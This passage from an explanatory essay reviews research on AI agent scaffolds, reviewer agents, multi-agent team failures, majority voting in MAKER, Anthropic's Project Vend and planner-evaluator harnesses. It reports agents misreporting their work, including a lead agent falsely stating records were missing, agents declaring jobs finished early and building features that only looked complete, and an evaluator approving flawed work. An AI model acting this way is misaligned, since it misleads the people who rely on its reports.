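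Even a reviewer that waits until the work is finished can lower the success rate by rejecting good work. Iyengar analysed agents that repaired real software, with a model judging each finished repair. When agents made only one attempt per task, discarding repairs that the judge rated below 50% reduced the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there was no other attempt to use instead. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts per task, and a stricter one worked best with four or more. This calculation counts a missing repair as no better than a wrong one, so a user who would rather have no repair than a faulty one might still prefer the strict judge after a single attempt.

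## Splitting a task among several agents

Besides adding a reviewer, developers can divide the work among several sub-agents. An agent is less likely to make mistakes on a smaller task, but a team of agents can also fail in ways that a single agent can't.

### What dividing the work gains and costs

Suppose the online shop wants to move all its code, which spans hundreds of files, to a new date library. A single agent would fill its context window long before it finished. An orchestrator can give each sub-agent ten files and an empty context window. The sub-agents can work in parallel, and if one stops early, the orchestrator can give its remaining files to another, as Greenblatt's orchestrator did.

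But each sub-agent knows only what the orchestrator tells it. If the orchestrator leaves out the rule about the payment records, a sub-agent may break it without having seen it. Two sub-agents may store dates in different formats, and each part of the code can still pass its own tests. Unless the orchestrator tells an agent to test the whole website, no agent is responsible for noticing that the parts don't work together.

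Losses at handoffs, where one agent passes work or instructions to another, compound like errors at steps. If a job passes through ten agents in a row, and each of the nine handoffs has a 97% chance of including everything the next agent needs, the chance that nothing gets lost is 0.97⁹, or 76%. Teams in which all the agents talk to each other have even more places to lose information, because any pair might need to agree on something. Three agents form three pairs, and seven agents form 21.

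These losses are easy to miss. In tests with *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for evaluating teams of agents, about 75% of failures produced no error message. The output looked plausible but was unusable, so an agent that received it would have had no obvious reason to stop.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

The best-known study of such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It covers seven frameworks for running several agents together, including ChatDev, which simulates a software company with agents as executives, programmers and testers. Expert annotators read 150 runs without a preset list of failures and grouped the problems they found into types. Several annotators then labelled the same runs separately and revised the definitions where they disagreed. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and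 1 means perfect agreement. A language model then used the final definitions to label more than 1,600 runs.

The result is a list of 14 failure modes in three groups, known as MAST. The percentages are shares of all the failures in the final version of the study:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
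| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), ending too early (6.2%) |

Many of these failures can also happen with a single agent, which may repeat a step, ignore a requirement or stop too early. Ignoring input and withholding information, the two modes that most clearly involve information getting lost between agents, make up less than 3% of the total. The groups describe where a failure shows up in a run, which is not always where it started.

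In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) ran into this problem when they tried to turn the runs into training exercises. They started with 423 runs labelled as misalignment between agents. In 258 of them, the model's partner was a program that only executed code, so there was no other agent to misunderstand. They then examined 242 runs from other frameworks and found only 39 clear cases in which an agent had misjudged what another agent knew or needed. In one, a supervisor agent supplied an account password when the agent that handled Spotify needed an access token. Ishfaq and Melo used the 39 cases to train a small model, but the training barely changed its weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether training can fix such failures.

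The models in MAST are also old, from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often today's agents fail in each way.

### Better prompts against a better structure

Cemri and colleagues tested two kinds of repair, better prompts and a new structure. In ChatDev, some conversations had ended before the agents had settled the requirements, because a junior agent could end them. The better prompts let only the senior agent end a conversation and told the agents that verified the code to look for unusual cases. The new structure sent the work back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the work had met every objection, or until the process reached a maximum number of rounds.

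The other system, AG2, solved school mathematics problems with two agents. Its improved prompt had a clearer layout and a section on verification. Its new structure used three agents: one to reason, one to write code, and one to check the answer and decide when to stop.

| System and test | Baseline | Better prompt | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs to specification | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
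| ChatDev, short coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The new structure for ChatDev produced the largest gain, 15.6 points. But the test had only 32 tasks, and the rise from 8 solved tasks to 13 is too small to rule out chance. In mathematics, rewriting the prompt worked at least as well as reorganising the agents.

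Cemri and colleagues conclude that neither simple fixes nor better models will be enough. They compare teams of agents to human organisations, which can fail badly when poorly designed, even if their members are skilled. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, a position paper from December 2025, makes the same comparison and recommends weighing the benefits of each added agent against its drawbacks.

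The ChatDev result supports the first part of their conclusion, since even the best version failed on most of the small programs. The part about better models was a prediction, because the repairs used only GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Teams of newer models

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) partly tested that prediction. They recorded more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, in the commercial harnesses Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Each agent had private documents and tools, and could see a directory of the other agents and message them. The agents shared a goal in some of the 488 scenarios and negotiated for rival owners in others.

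Even when they shared a goal, the agents often failed to ask each other for help. In the legal scenarios, a lead agent had to write a document using records held by specialist agents, but it often contacted nobody unless the task named the missing records. One lead agent stated in an antitrust report that an expert's report and a data file had not been provided, although agents it had never contacted held both. Lead agents also submitted their work while still waiting for replies, more often in larger teams.

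Agents were no better at checking what other agents told them. Some redid calculations, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent reopened a document or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim. When one agent wrongly said it had no access to something, the others believed it and stopped trying to access it.

These results support the prediction that better models won't remove coordination failures. They don't show how much improvements in models have helped, because the team didn't run older models on the same scenarios. Simple fixes also look more useful here than Cemri and colleagues suggest. Naming the missing records in the task led agents to ask for them, though the person writing the task has to know what is missing. Ordinary software could also block a submission while a request is still open.

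Reorganising a team of agents may help less than giving it better information. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Changing one feature at a time, they found that going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did adding a hierarchy or giving each agent a role. But on questions that required information from several documents, letting the agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

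Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often suppressed a correct answer held by a minority. Even among debates that ended well, 91.2% of a sample of 500 contained at least one error. In failed debates, the group was less likely to recover. It kept a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of them, compared with 8% of successful debates. Part of that difference is to be expected, because a group that never corrects its understanding will usually give a wrong answer. The experiments also used open models, some of them small, and tested debates over one question rather than the division of a long task.

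Comparisons between teams and single agents often mix up the effects of structure and information. A team may make more searches, read more text or use more context windows, so it can do better because it knows more. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to isolate structure by having Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction-market questions under five coordination structures, with the same tools and prompt template and no web search. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no two structures differed significantly. They could easily have missed a moderate difference with 100 questions, but the result doesn't support the idea that structure alone makes a large difference.

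### A million steps without an error

Decomposition has a much better record when the parts are tiny and several agents do each one. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has only about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Suppose instead that three such agents do each step independently and the scaffold takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong:

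3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0298%

The chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to about 74%. The agents are no better than before, and the work costs three times as much.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) carried this idea much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models working alone almost always failed with more than five or six disks.

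Their system, called MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. It works as follows:

1. The scaffold gives an agent the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no other history.
2. The agent returns a single move and the position that follows from it.
3. The scaffold discards the answer if it is too long or in the wrong format.
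4. More agents answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The scaffold passes the winning position to the next agent and starts again.

Voting until one answer has a clear lead uses few votes on easy steps and more on disputed ones. Let *p* be the chance that an agent's answer is correct, and let *k* be the lead an answer needs. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, and that answer wins with probability

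1 / (1 + (*p*/(1−*p*))^*k*)

If *p* is 99%, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one step in 970,000, but the chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle is still only 34%. A lead of four raises the chance to about 99% and takes an average of just over four votes per step. Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a task 100 times longer needs a lead only about one vote larger.

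GPT-4.1 mini made an error on roughly one short answer in a thousand, so a lead of three votes was enough. The system made every move correctly without any change to the model's weights. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that several more advanced models would have cost more for the same reliability.

Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted also helped. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model had become confused and kept going. An earlier version of the scaffold tried to repair formatting mistakes, but discarding those answers worked better because their reasoning was often wrong too.

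The number of moves given to each agent greatly affects the cost. Two agents agree only when all their moves match, which is rare over a long series. By the paper's formula, with 99% accuracy per move and a target of 95% success over a million moves, giving each agent 100 moves would cost about twice as much as giving it one, and giving it 1,000 would cost about 17,000 times as much.

This is strong evidence that reliability doesn't always have to come from training. Tiny steps also give an agent few chances to cut corners. An agent that makes one move can't skip half the job or declare the whole job finished, because the scaffold tracks what remains.

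### What voting needs

Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent the strategy and defined in the scaffold what counted as a step. The position of the disks also contained everything the next agent needed, so handoffs lost no information. Few jobs are like this. A programmer looking for a bug doesn't know the steps beforehand, and something learned in the first file may matter in the fiftieth. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to automatically find good ways to split a task.

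Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare. Votes on a move are easy to count, but agents that repair the same bug will probably write different code. A scaffold could have them vote on something narrower, such as which function contains the bug, or it could run tests on each repair. It's much less clear what agents would vote on for a literature survey or a research plan. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes the same combination of small parts and voting for business tasks, in response to the failures that Cemri and colleagues described.

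Finally, voting is reliable only if agents give the correct answer more often than any wrong one. If they choose the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the correct answer wins only 23% of the time. When all the voters are the same model, a habit from training could easily produce such a shared error.

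To check for shared errors before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice. No step went wrong both times. This was reassuring, but by the rule of three the full puzzle could still have contained around 300 such steps. During the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. The correct answer won every time, but losing a single vote would have ruined the solution.

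Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle faster and more cheaply. They chose it to study whether agents can carry out a known plan, which they treat as a separate ability from devising one. Jobs such as checking thousands of invoices against fixed rules may be similar enough to the puzzle for the same method to work. The failures that troubled Greenblatt mostly came from jobs that are harder to divide into steps whose answers can be compared.

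### Which tasks gain from more agents

A broader study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared single agents with four kinds of team on more ordinary work. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. In independent teams, agents worked alone and the scaffold joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralized teams had an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work. Decentralized teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with direct messages between the other agents. Tools and prompts were the same throughout, and each team shared a computing budget equal to a single agent's.

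| Task | Single agent (%) | Best team (%) | Worst team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 (centralized) | 55 (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63 | 66 (decentralized) | 56 (independent) |
| Web research | 32 | 35 (decentralized) | 21 (independent) |
| Software repair | 52 | 51 (hybrid) | 44 (independent) |
| Terminal tasks | 34 | 35 (independent) | 28 (centralized) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 35 (hybrid) | 17 (independent) |

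Financial analysis gained most because it divides into parts that agents could start without each other's results. One agent could read the news about a merger, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations. The orchestrator combined their results at the end.

The Minecraft tasks had steps that depended on each other. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Looking up the recipe took one action and every agent could already see the inventory, so dividing the work saved nothing and used up the budget on messages.

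No team of agents beat a single agent at software repair, although the work looks easy to divide. Kim, Gu and colleagues think this is because the single agents were already good at it. They estimate from a statistical model of all the results that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of an AI model with a software or terminal benchmark.

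The rule is still shaky as a general guide. A decentralized team gained a few points on office tasks, even though those tasks were well above the threshold. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark. How well a task splits into parts that can proceed separately explains the largest gain and the largest loss more directly.

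An orchestrator that checks the parts seems to matter. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 54% for centralized teams and 53% for single agents. They also report a larger difference in error amplification, which was 17.2-fold for independent teams and 4.4-fold for centralized ones, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text in the agents' logs. Orchestrators also reduced failures to use a fact established earlier, which handoffs might be expected to cause, from 16–25% for single agents to 8% for centralized teams.

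The shared budget makes the comparison fair but puts teams at a disadvantage, because messages between agents leave less of it for the work. A developer willing to pay more for a team might see larger gains, but the cost rises quickly. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a centralized team about 28, and the study projects about 157 for a team of ten.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, although total use kept rising as the team grew. Token use doesn't measure whether the applications worked, so this result doesn't show that eight agents are best.

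### A manager with the same weights

Anthropic tried to make an unreliable agent more reliable by adding a manager. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's office run by a version of Claude called Claudius. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and free goods. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it a newer model, better tools and a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions.

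After Cash arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item. Cash and Claudius sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash.

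Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Other changes helped more. Anthropic prompted Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, and changed its inventory system to always show what each item had cost. A second new agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other merchandise, and many of its products made a profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius worked better than Cash partly because its job was clearly separate, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. Because Anthropic changed so many things at once, including the model, nobody can say how much each change contributed.

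The improvements didn't hold up well when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test the shop in their newsroom. According to a reporter's account carried by To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes". The journalists also staged a boardroom coup against Cash.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, a manager with the same weights probably had the same weakness. Better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, but Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

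## How much a scaffold adds as models improve

Anthropic changed its shop's model and scaffold together, but other developers have changed one and kept the other fixed. Their results are relevant to a principle from Anthropic's Rajasekaran, who wrote in March 2026 that each part of a scaffold is based on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that this assumption may be wrong or become outdated as models improve. If every such assumption turned out to be wrong or outdated, scaffolds would eventually shrink to a loop and a few tools.

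### An agent that finished too soon

Rajasekaran's clearest example is an early Anthropic scaffold for building software. One agent turned a specification into a list of tasks, and another built the features one at a time and left notes for the next session. The scaffold ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrapped up its work too early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety".

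The usual remedy for a full context window is compaction, which replaces older conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Compaction was not enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, so the team used context resets. The scaffold ended the session and started a new agent with an empty window and a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets solved the problem, but they took extra time and tokens, and the new agent depended on what the previous one had written in the file.

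The habit had largely disappeared in Opus 4.5, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets after moving to that model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a later post about its service for running agents, calls the resets "dead weight" on the newer model.

The scaffold had kept Sonnet 4.5 out of the situation that triggered the habit, while the new model mostly didn't have it. This supports the view that changing the weights can remove a failure that a scaffold only works around. But Anthropic doesn't explain what it changed in training or whether it was trying to fix this problem. The habit may also have persisted on other kinds of work, since Greenblatt often saw it in Opus 4.5.

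### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

Rajasekaran's next scaffold addressed two other weaknesses. Given a short request, the model tended to build too little, and when asked to judge its own work, it praised even mediocre results. The new scaffold divided the job among three agents:

- The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It left out technical details, because a mistake there could spread to everything built on it.
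- The generator wrote the software one feature at a time, in rounds called sprints.
- The evaluator, a reviewer with its own browser, clicked through the running application as a user would. It scored each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and failed the sprint if any score fell below a fixed threshold.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One sprint, on a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator usually described faults specifically enough for the generator to fix them without investigating further.

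At first, the evaluator graded poorly. It would find a real problem, then reason that the problem was minor and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong, and rewrote its prompt to correct them. After several rounds, its grading was reasonable, although it still missed small layout faults and bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly. Rajasekaran nevertheless found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

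To test the scaffold, Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games. Opus 4.5 working alone produced something that looked plausible, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. With the scaffold, the planner turned the same one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the resulting game could be played. It still had flaws, including a wall that the player couldn't get past. The scaffolded run cost over 20 times as much as the solo run.

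This was one pair of runs, judged by the person who built the scaffold, and it doesn't separate the effect of the structure from the effect of spending more. The same money would have paid for about 20 solo runs. If each had an independent 10% chance of producing a working game, the chance of getting at least one would be about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). But someone would have to test up to 20 games to find it, which is the kind of work the evaluator was doing.

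An earlier experiment with website design shows that part of the gain can come from the wording of the prompts alone. Rajasekaran gave both the generator and the evaluator written criteria for good design, including penalties for generic layouts. The generator's first attempts, made before the evaluator gave any feedback, were better than designs made without criteria. Further rounds generally raised the scores, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one.

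### Taking the parts away

Rajasekaran then tried to make the scaffold cheaper. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse, and it was hard to tell which part had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, which came out during this work, the sprints were unnecessary because the generator could work coherently for more than two hours without them.

The scaffold kept its planner because the generator still built less without it. It also kept the evaluator, which now checked the work at the end of a build instead of after every sprint. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still caught important gaps on harder ones.

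One of the harder tasks, building a music production program that runs in a browser, took about four hours and cost $124. Like the agents that frustrated Greenblatt, the generator built features that looked finished but weren't. The evaluator reported that users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off but didn't record anything.

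METR's measurements of the same two models fit this account. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports estimates of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. A model that can work for longer has less need of a scaffold that divides its work into short rounds. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

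### The same service, built forty times

Rajasekaran's comparisons rely on one person's judgement of a few runs. Naresh Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, repeated one task many times and graded the results automatically. The agents had to build a small service for finding products in a shop that would check incoming requests, query another system, and publish the first product from each successful search to a message queue.

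Every agent received the same written brief. Half also worked in what Jain calls a behavioural harness, which added specifications of the systems involved, examples, and tools that tested the service as the agent wrote it. After each run, a separate program applied 178 acceptance tests the agent had not seen. A run counted as a success only if the service passed all of them.

GPT-6 Sol, a leading model that Jain ran with little reasoning, succeeded in all ten runs without the extra scaffold and all ten with it. The scaffold raised the average cost from $0.41 to $2.68 and nearly tripled the time. The agents also used about ten times as many tokens with the scaffold, although Jain had expected it to save tokens.

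GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, succeeded in three of ten runs alone and in all ten with the scaffold. If the scaffold made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. A developer could therefore add a scaffold instead of using a better model. Here that was cheaper, since Luna with the scaffold cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without it.

An agent that succeeds ten times out of ten could still have a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. If Sol alone failed 15% of the time, it would still succeed ten times in a row in about one experiment out of five. The scaffold may therefore make Sol more reliable, but the results suggest that any gain on this task is small compared with Luna's, and many users wouldn't want it at seven times the cost.

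### A maker's own scaffold against a plain one

AI companies build scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, around their own models. A tester can measure how much these add by running the same model in a generic scaffold. SWE-bench, a widely used collection of software repair tasks, compares models using a generic scaffold, a simple loop that gives the model a command line and no other tools.

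The business software company Ramp ran coding agents both in their own scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, reproduced the largest and smallest losses from Ramp's data and set them against a general index of model strength from the firm Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Strength index | Own scaffold (% solved) | Generic scaffold (% solved) | Change in points |
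|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |

Across 13 models, the stronger ones tended to lose fewer points in the generic scaffold. Strength accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the losses, and with a *p*-value of 0.051, chance could explain the pattern. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra are almost equally strong on the index, yet one lost less than a point and the other nearly ten, so the individual model or its scaffold evidently matters too.

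A more tightly controlled test found that, on average, AI companies' own scaffolds had no advantage over a neutral one. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran the same 80 private coding tasks in both kinds of scaffold. Opus 4.8's success rate was 1.25 percentage points lower in its company's scaffold than in the neutral one (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +7.5), while GPT-5.5's was 1.25 points higher (−4.4 to +6.9).

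For Opus 4.8, the average hid two opposite effects. The model scored 9.0 points lower with Anthropic's scaffold than with the neutral one on 61 tasks from software projects, but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs another test. If it holds, a scaffold can greatly change scores on each kind of task even when the overall average shows no difference.

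Arjmandi also found that the time limit stopped 81 runs, and in 22 of them the agent had already written a correct repair. A scaffold that tested the code and submitted it in time could have saved those 22 runs without making the model better at programming.

Some comparisons show much larger differences. *Aftermarket harnesses*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, cites results from the security company Endor Labs, in which GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% in OpenAI's Codex and 87.2% in Cursor, a competitor's scaffold. Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor. Arjmandi found almost no average difference for GPT-5.5, but used other tasks and a different rival scaffold. Even with a strong model, the choice of scaffold can make a large difference on some tasks, and the model maker's own scaffold isn't always the best.

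### Models that rewrite their own scaffolds

If models could improve their own scaffolds, developers wouldn't have to keep deciding which parts to add and remove. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games played on coloured grids. Nobody tells the agent the rules, the goal or what the controls do. Scores run from 0 to 100. Agents earn credit for each level they complete, but less if they use more actions than people needed.

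In each experiment, a model built a complete scaffold from a nearly empty project. The scaffold then called the same model to play five practice games. The model received the code, scores, costs and records of play, and could revise any part of the scaffold. Another round of games and a second revision followed. Lehmann and Vahdati tested every version on 20 further games for which the model received no feedback. They ran nine combinations of model and reasoning effort three times each, producing 27 scaffolds.

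After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the practice games but by only 2.80 on the unseen games. The 95% interval for the unseen games runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be a useful gain or a small loss. On these games, nine scaffolds improved by at least five points, three got worse by at least five, and 15 changed by less than five.

Two scaffolds that GPT-5.6 Sol built show how widely the results varied. In one, Sol fixed problems with action limits and memory, and the score on the unseen games rose from 29 to 54 at almost the same cost. In the other, Sol replaced a continuous chain of model responses with separate calls and a small memory. The cost per game fell from $31 to $7, but the score also dropped from 44 to 22.

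The models never left a scaffold unchanged, even when the existing version was the best one, and each of their 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. A rule that kept whichever version scored highest on the practice games would have produced an average gain of 4.53 points on the unseen games, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. It would have kept the original in nine cases. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test, but the gain suggests that the models were worse at deciding when to accept a change than at producing one.

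A good scaffold also couldn't compensate for a model that was too weak for the games. Two weaker models, Terra and Luna, didn't score higher when Lehmann and Vahdati put them into scaffolds that Sol had built. Sol itself did badly in scaffolds that a Sonnet model had built.

### A better scaffold against a better model

The same games allow a rough comparison between improving the scaffold and improving the model. Sol scored 38.3 on the public games in a simple scaffold that preserved its reasoning and summarised older material, and 100 in scaffolds that people had helped design. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 99.9 on the official leaderboard with a simple scaffold. Both results were about 62 points higher than Sol's score in the simple scaffold.

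The two figures are not fully comparable, because Astra's score comes from a separate evaluation. At least one group of designers also used all the public games to choose its method, which makes a perfect score on them less impressive. Still, the older model got nearly perfect results with an elaborate scaffold, and a newer model then came close to the same result without one. On tasks like these, a scaffold gives developers early access to abilities that later models have without it.

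The gains between models also look large for ordinary software work. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) measured whether agents could build complete web products through a long series of feature requests. Across three releases of one model family, the share of fully working products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. By contrast, no model in Ramp's data gained more than 9.8 points from its own scaffold. The tasks differ, so the comparison only indicates the scale of the two effects.

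OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how agents performed on real work that the company's researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated completion rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But OpenAI's models, scaffolds and working habits may all have changed during those months, so better models may not explain the whole gain.

In METR's latest measurements, the time horizon on its mostly software tasks doubled about every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Suppose a scaffold lets an agent handle tasks *m* times as long. At that rate of progress, new models would match the scaffold's advantage after

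3.6 × log₂(*m*) months

A scaffold that doubles the length of the tasks an agent can manage is therefore worth less than four months of model progress, and one that increases it tenfold is worth about a year. A team that spends half a year building a scaffold that doubles the length may finish after the next model has made it unnecessary. If a good scaffold takes a week to build, months of better results could easily justify the work.

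This calculation applies best to tasks that a program can check. METR found less progress on work that requires judgement. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

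Progress within companies is uneven too. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that time horizons in real work are much shorter than METR's trend suggests. By his estimate, extending that trend to September 2026 gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. OpenAI's internal data implied a horizon of about 12 minutes, or 1/133 as long.

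The gap may partly reflect impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, agents couldn't complete more than 80% at any task length. But if Naam is broadly right, scaffolds for messy work will stay useful for longer than METR's doubling rate implies.

### How harder tasks move the boundary

Whether scaffolds become unnecessary also depends on what people ask agents to do. A simple model shows why. Suppose that an agent with a time horizon *H* completes a task of length *L* with probability 0.5^(*L*/*H*), and that a scaffold doubles *H*. The gain from the scaffold then depends on how long the task is compared with the agent's own horizon:

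| Task length ÷ horizon | Success alone (%) | Success with scaffold (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93 | 97 | 3 |
| 1 | 50 | 71 | 21 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3 |

The same scaffold adds little on tasks that are either easy for the model or far beyond it. If a new model's horizon is ten times as long and users keep giving it the same hour-long jobs, a gain of 21 points shrinks to 3. If their jobs also become ten times as long, the gain stays at 21.

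The formula assumes that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, which Ord no longer believes, so its exact numbers don't mean much. But the pattern fits most of the experiments. Jain's task was easy for Sol and difficult but possible for Luna. Terra and Luna seem to have been too weak for the ARC games, whatever the scaffold. Rajasekaran found the evaluator useful only for the parts of a build that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet handle reliably.

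Rajasekaran concludes that the range of useful scaffolds moves as models improve but doesn't shrink. This may be too optimistic about any particular part of a scaffold, since the simple model assumes that the scaffold still doubles the horizon of a better model. Context resets didn't do this for Opus 4.5, which had mostly lost the habit they were meant to counter, so longer tasks alone would not have made them useful again.

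Even very capable models can benefit from a reviewer that finds the last few faults, provided that its false alarms don't lead the agent to break features that already work. The three strongest models in Catasta's study passed up to 98% of the individual test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Products had an average of 32 plans each, and an agent that passed each plan independently 98% of the time would pass all 32 in about 52% of builds.

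### What a better model still needs

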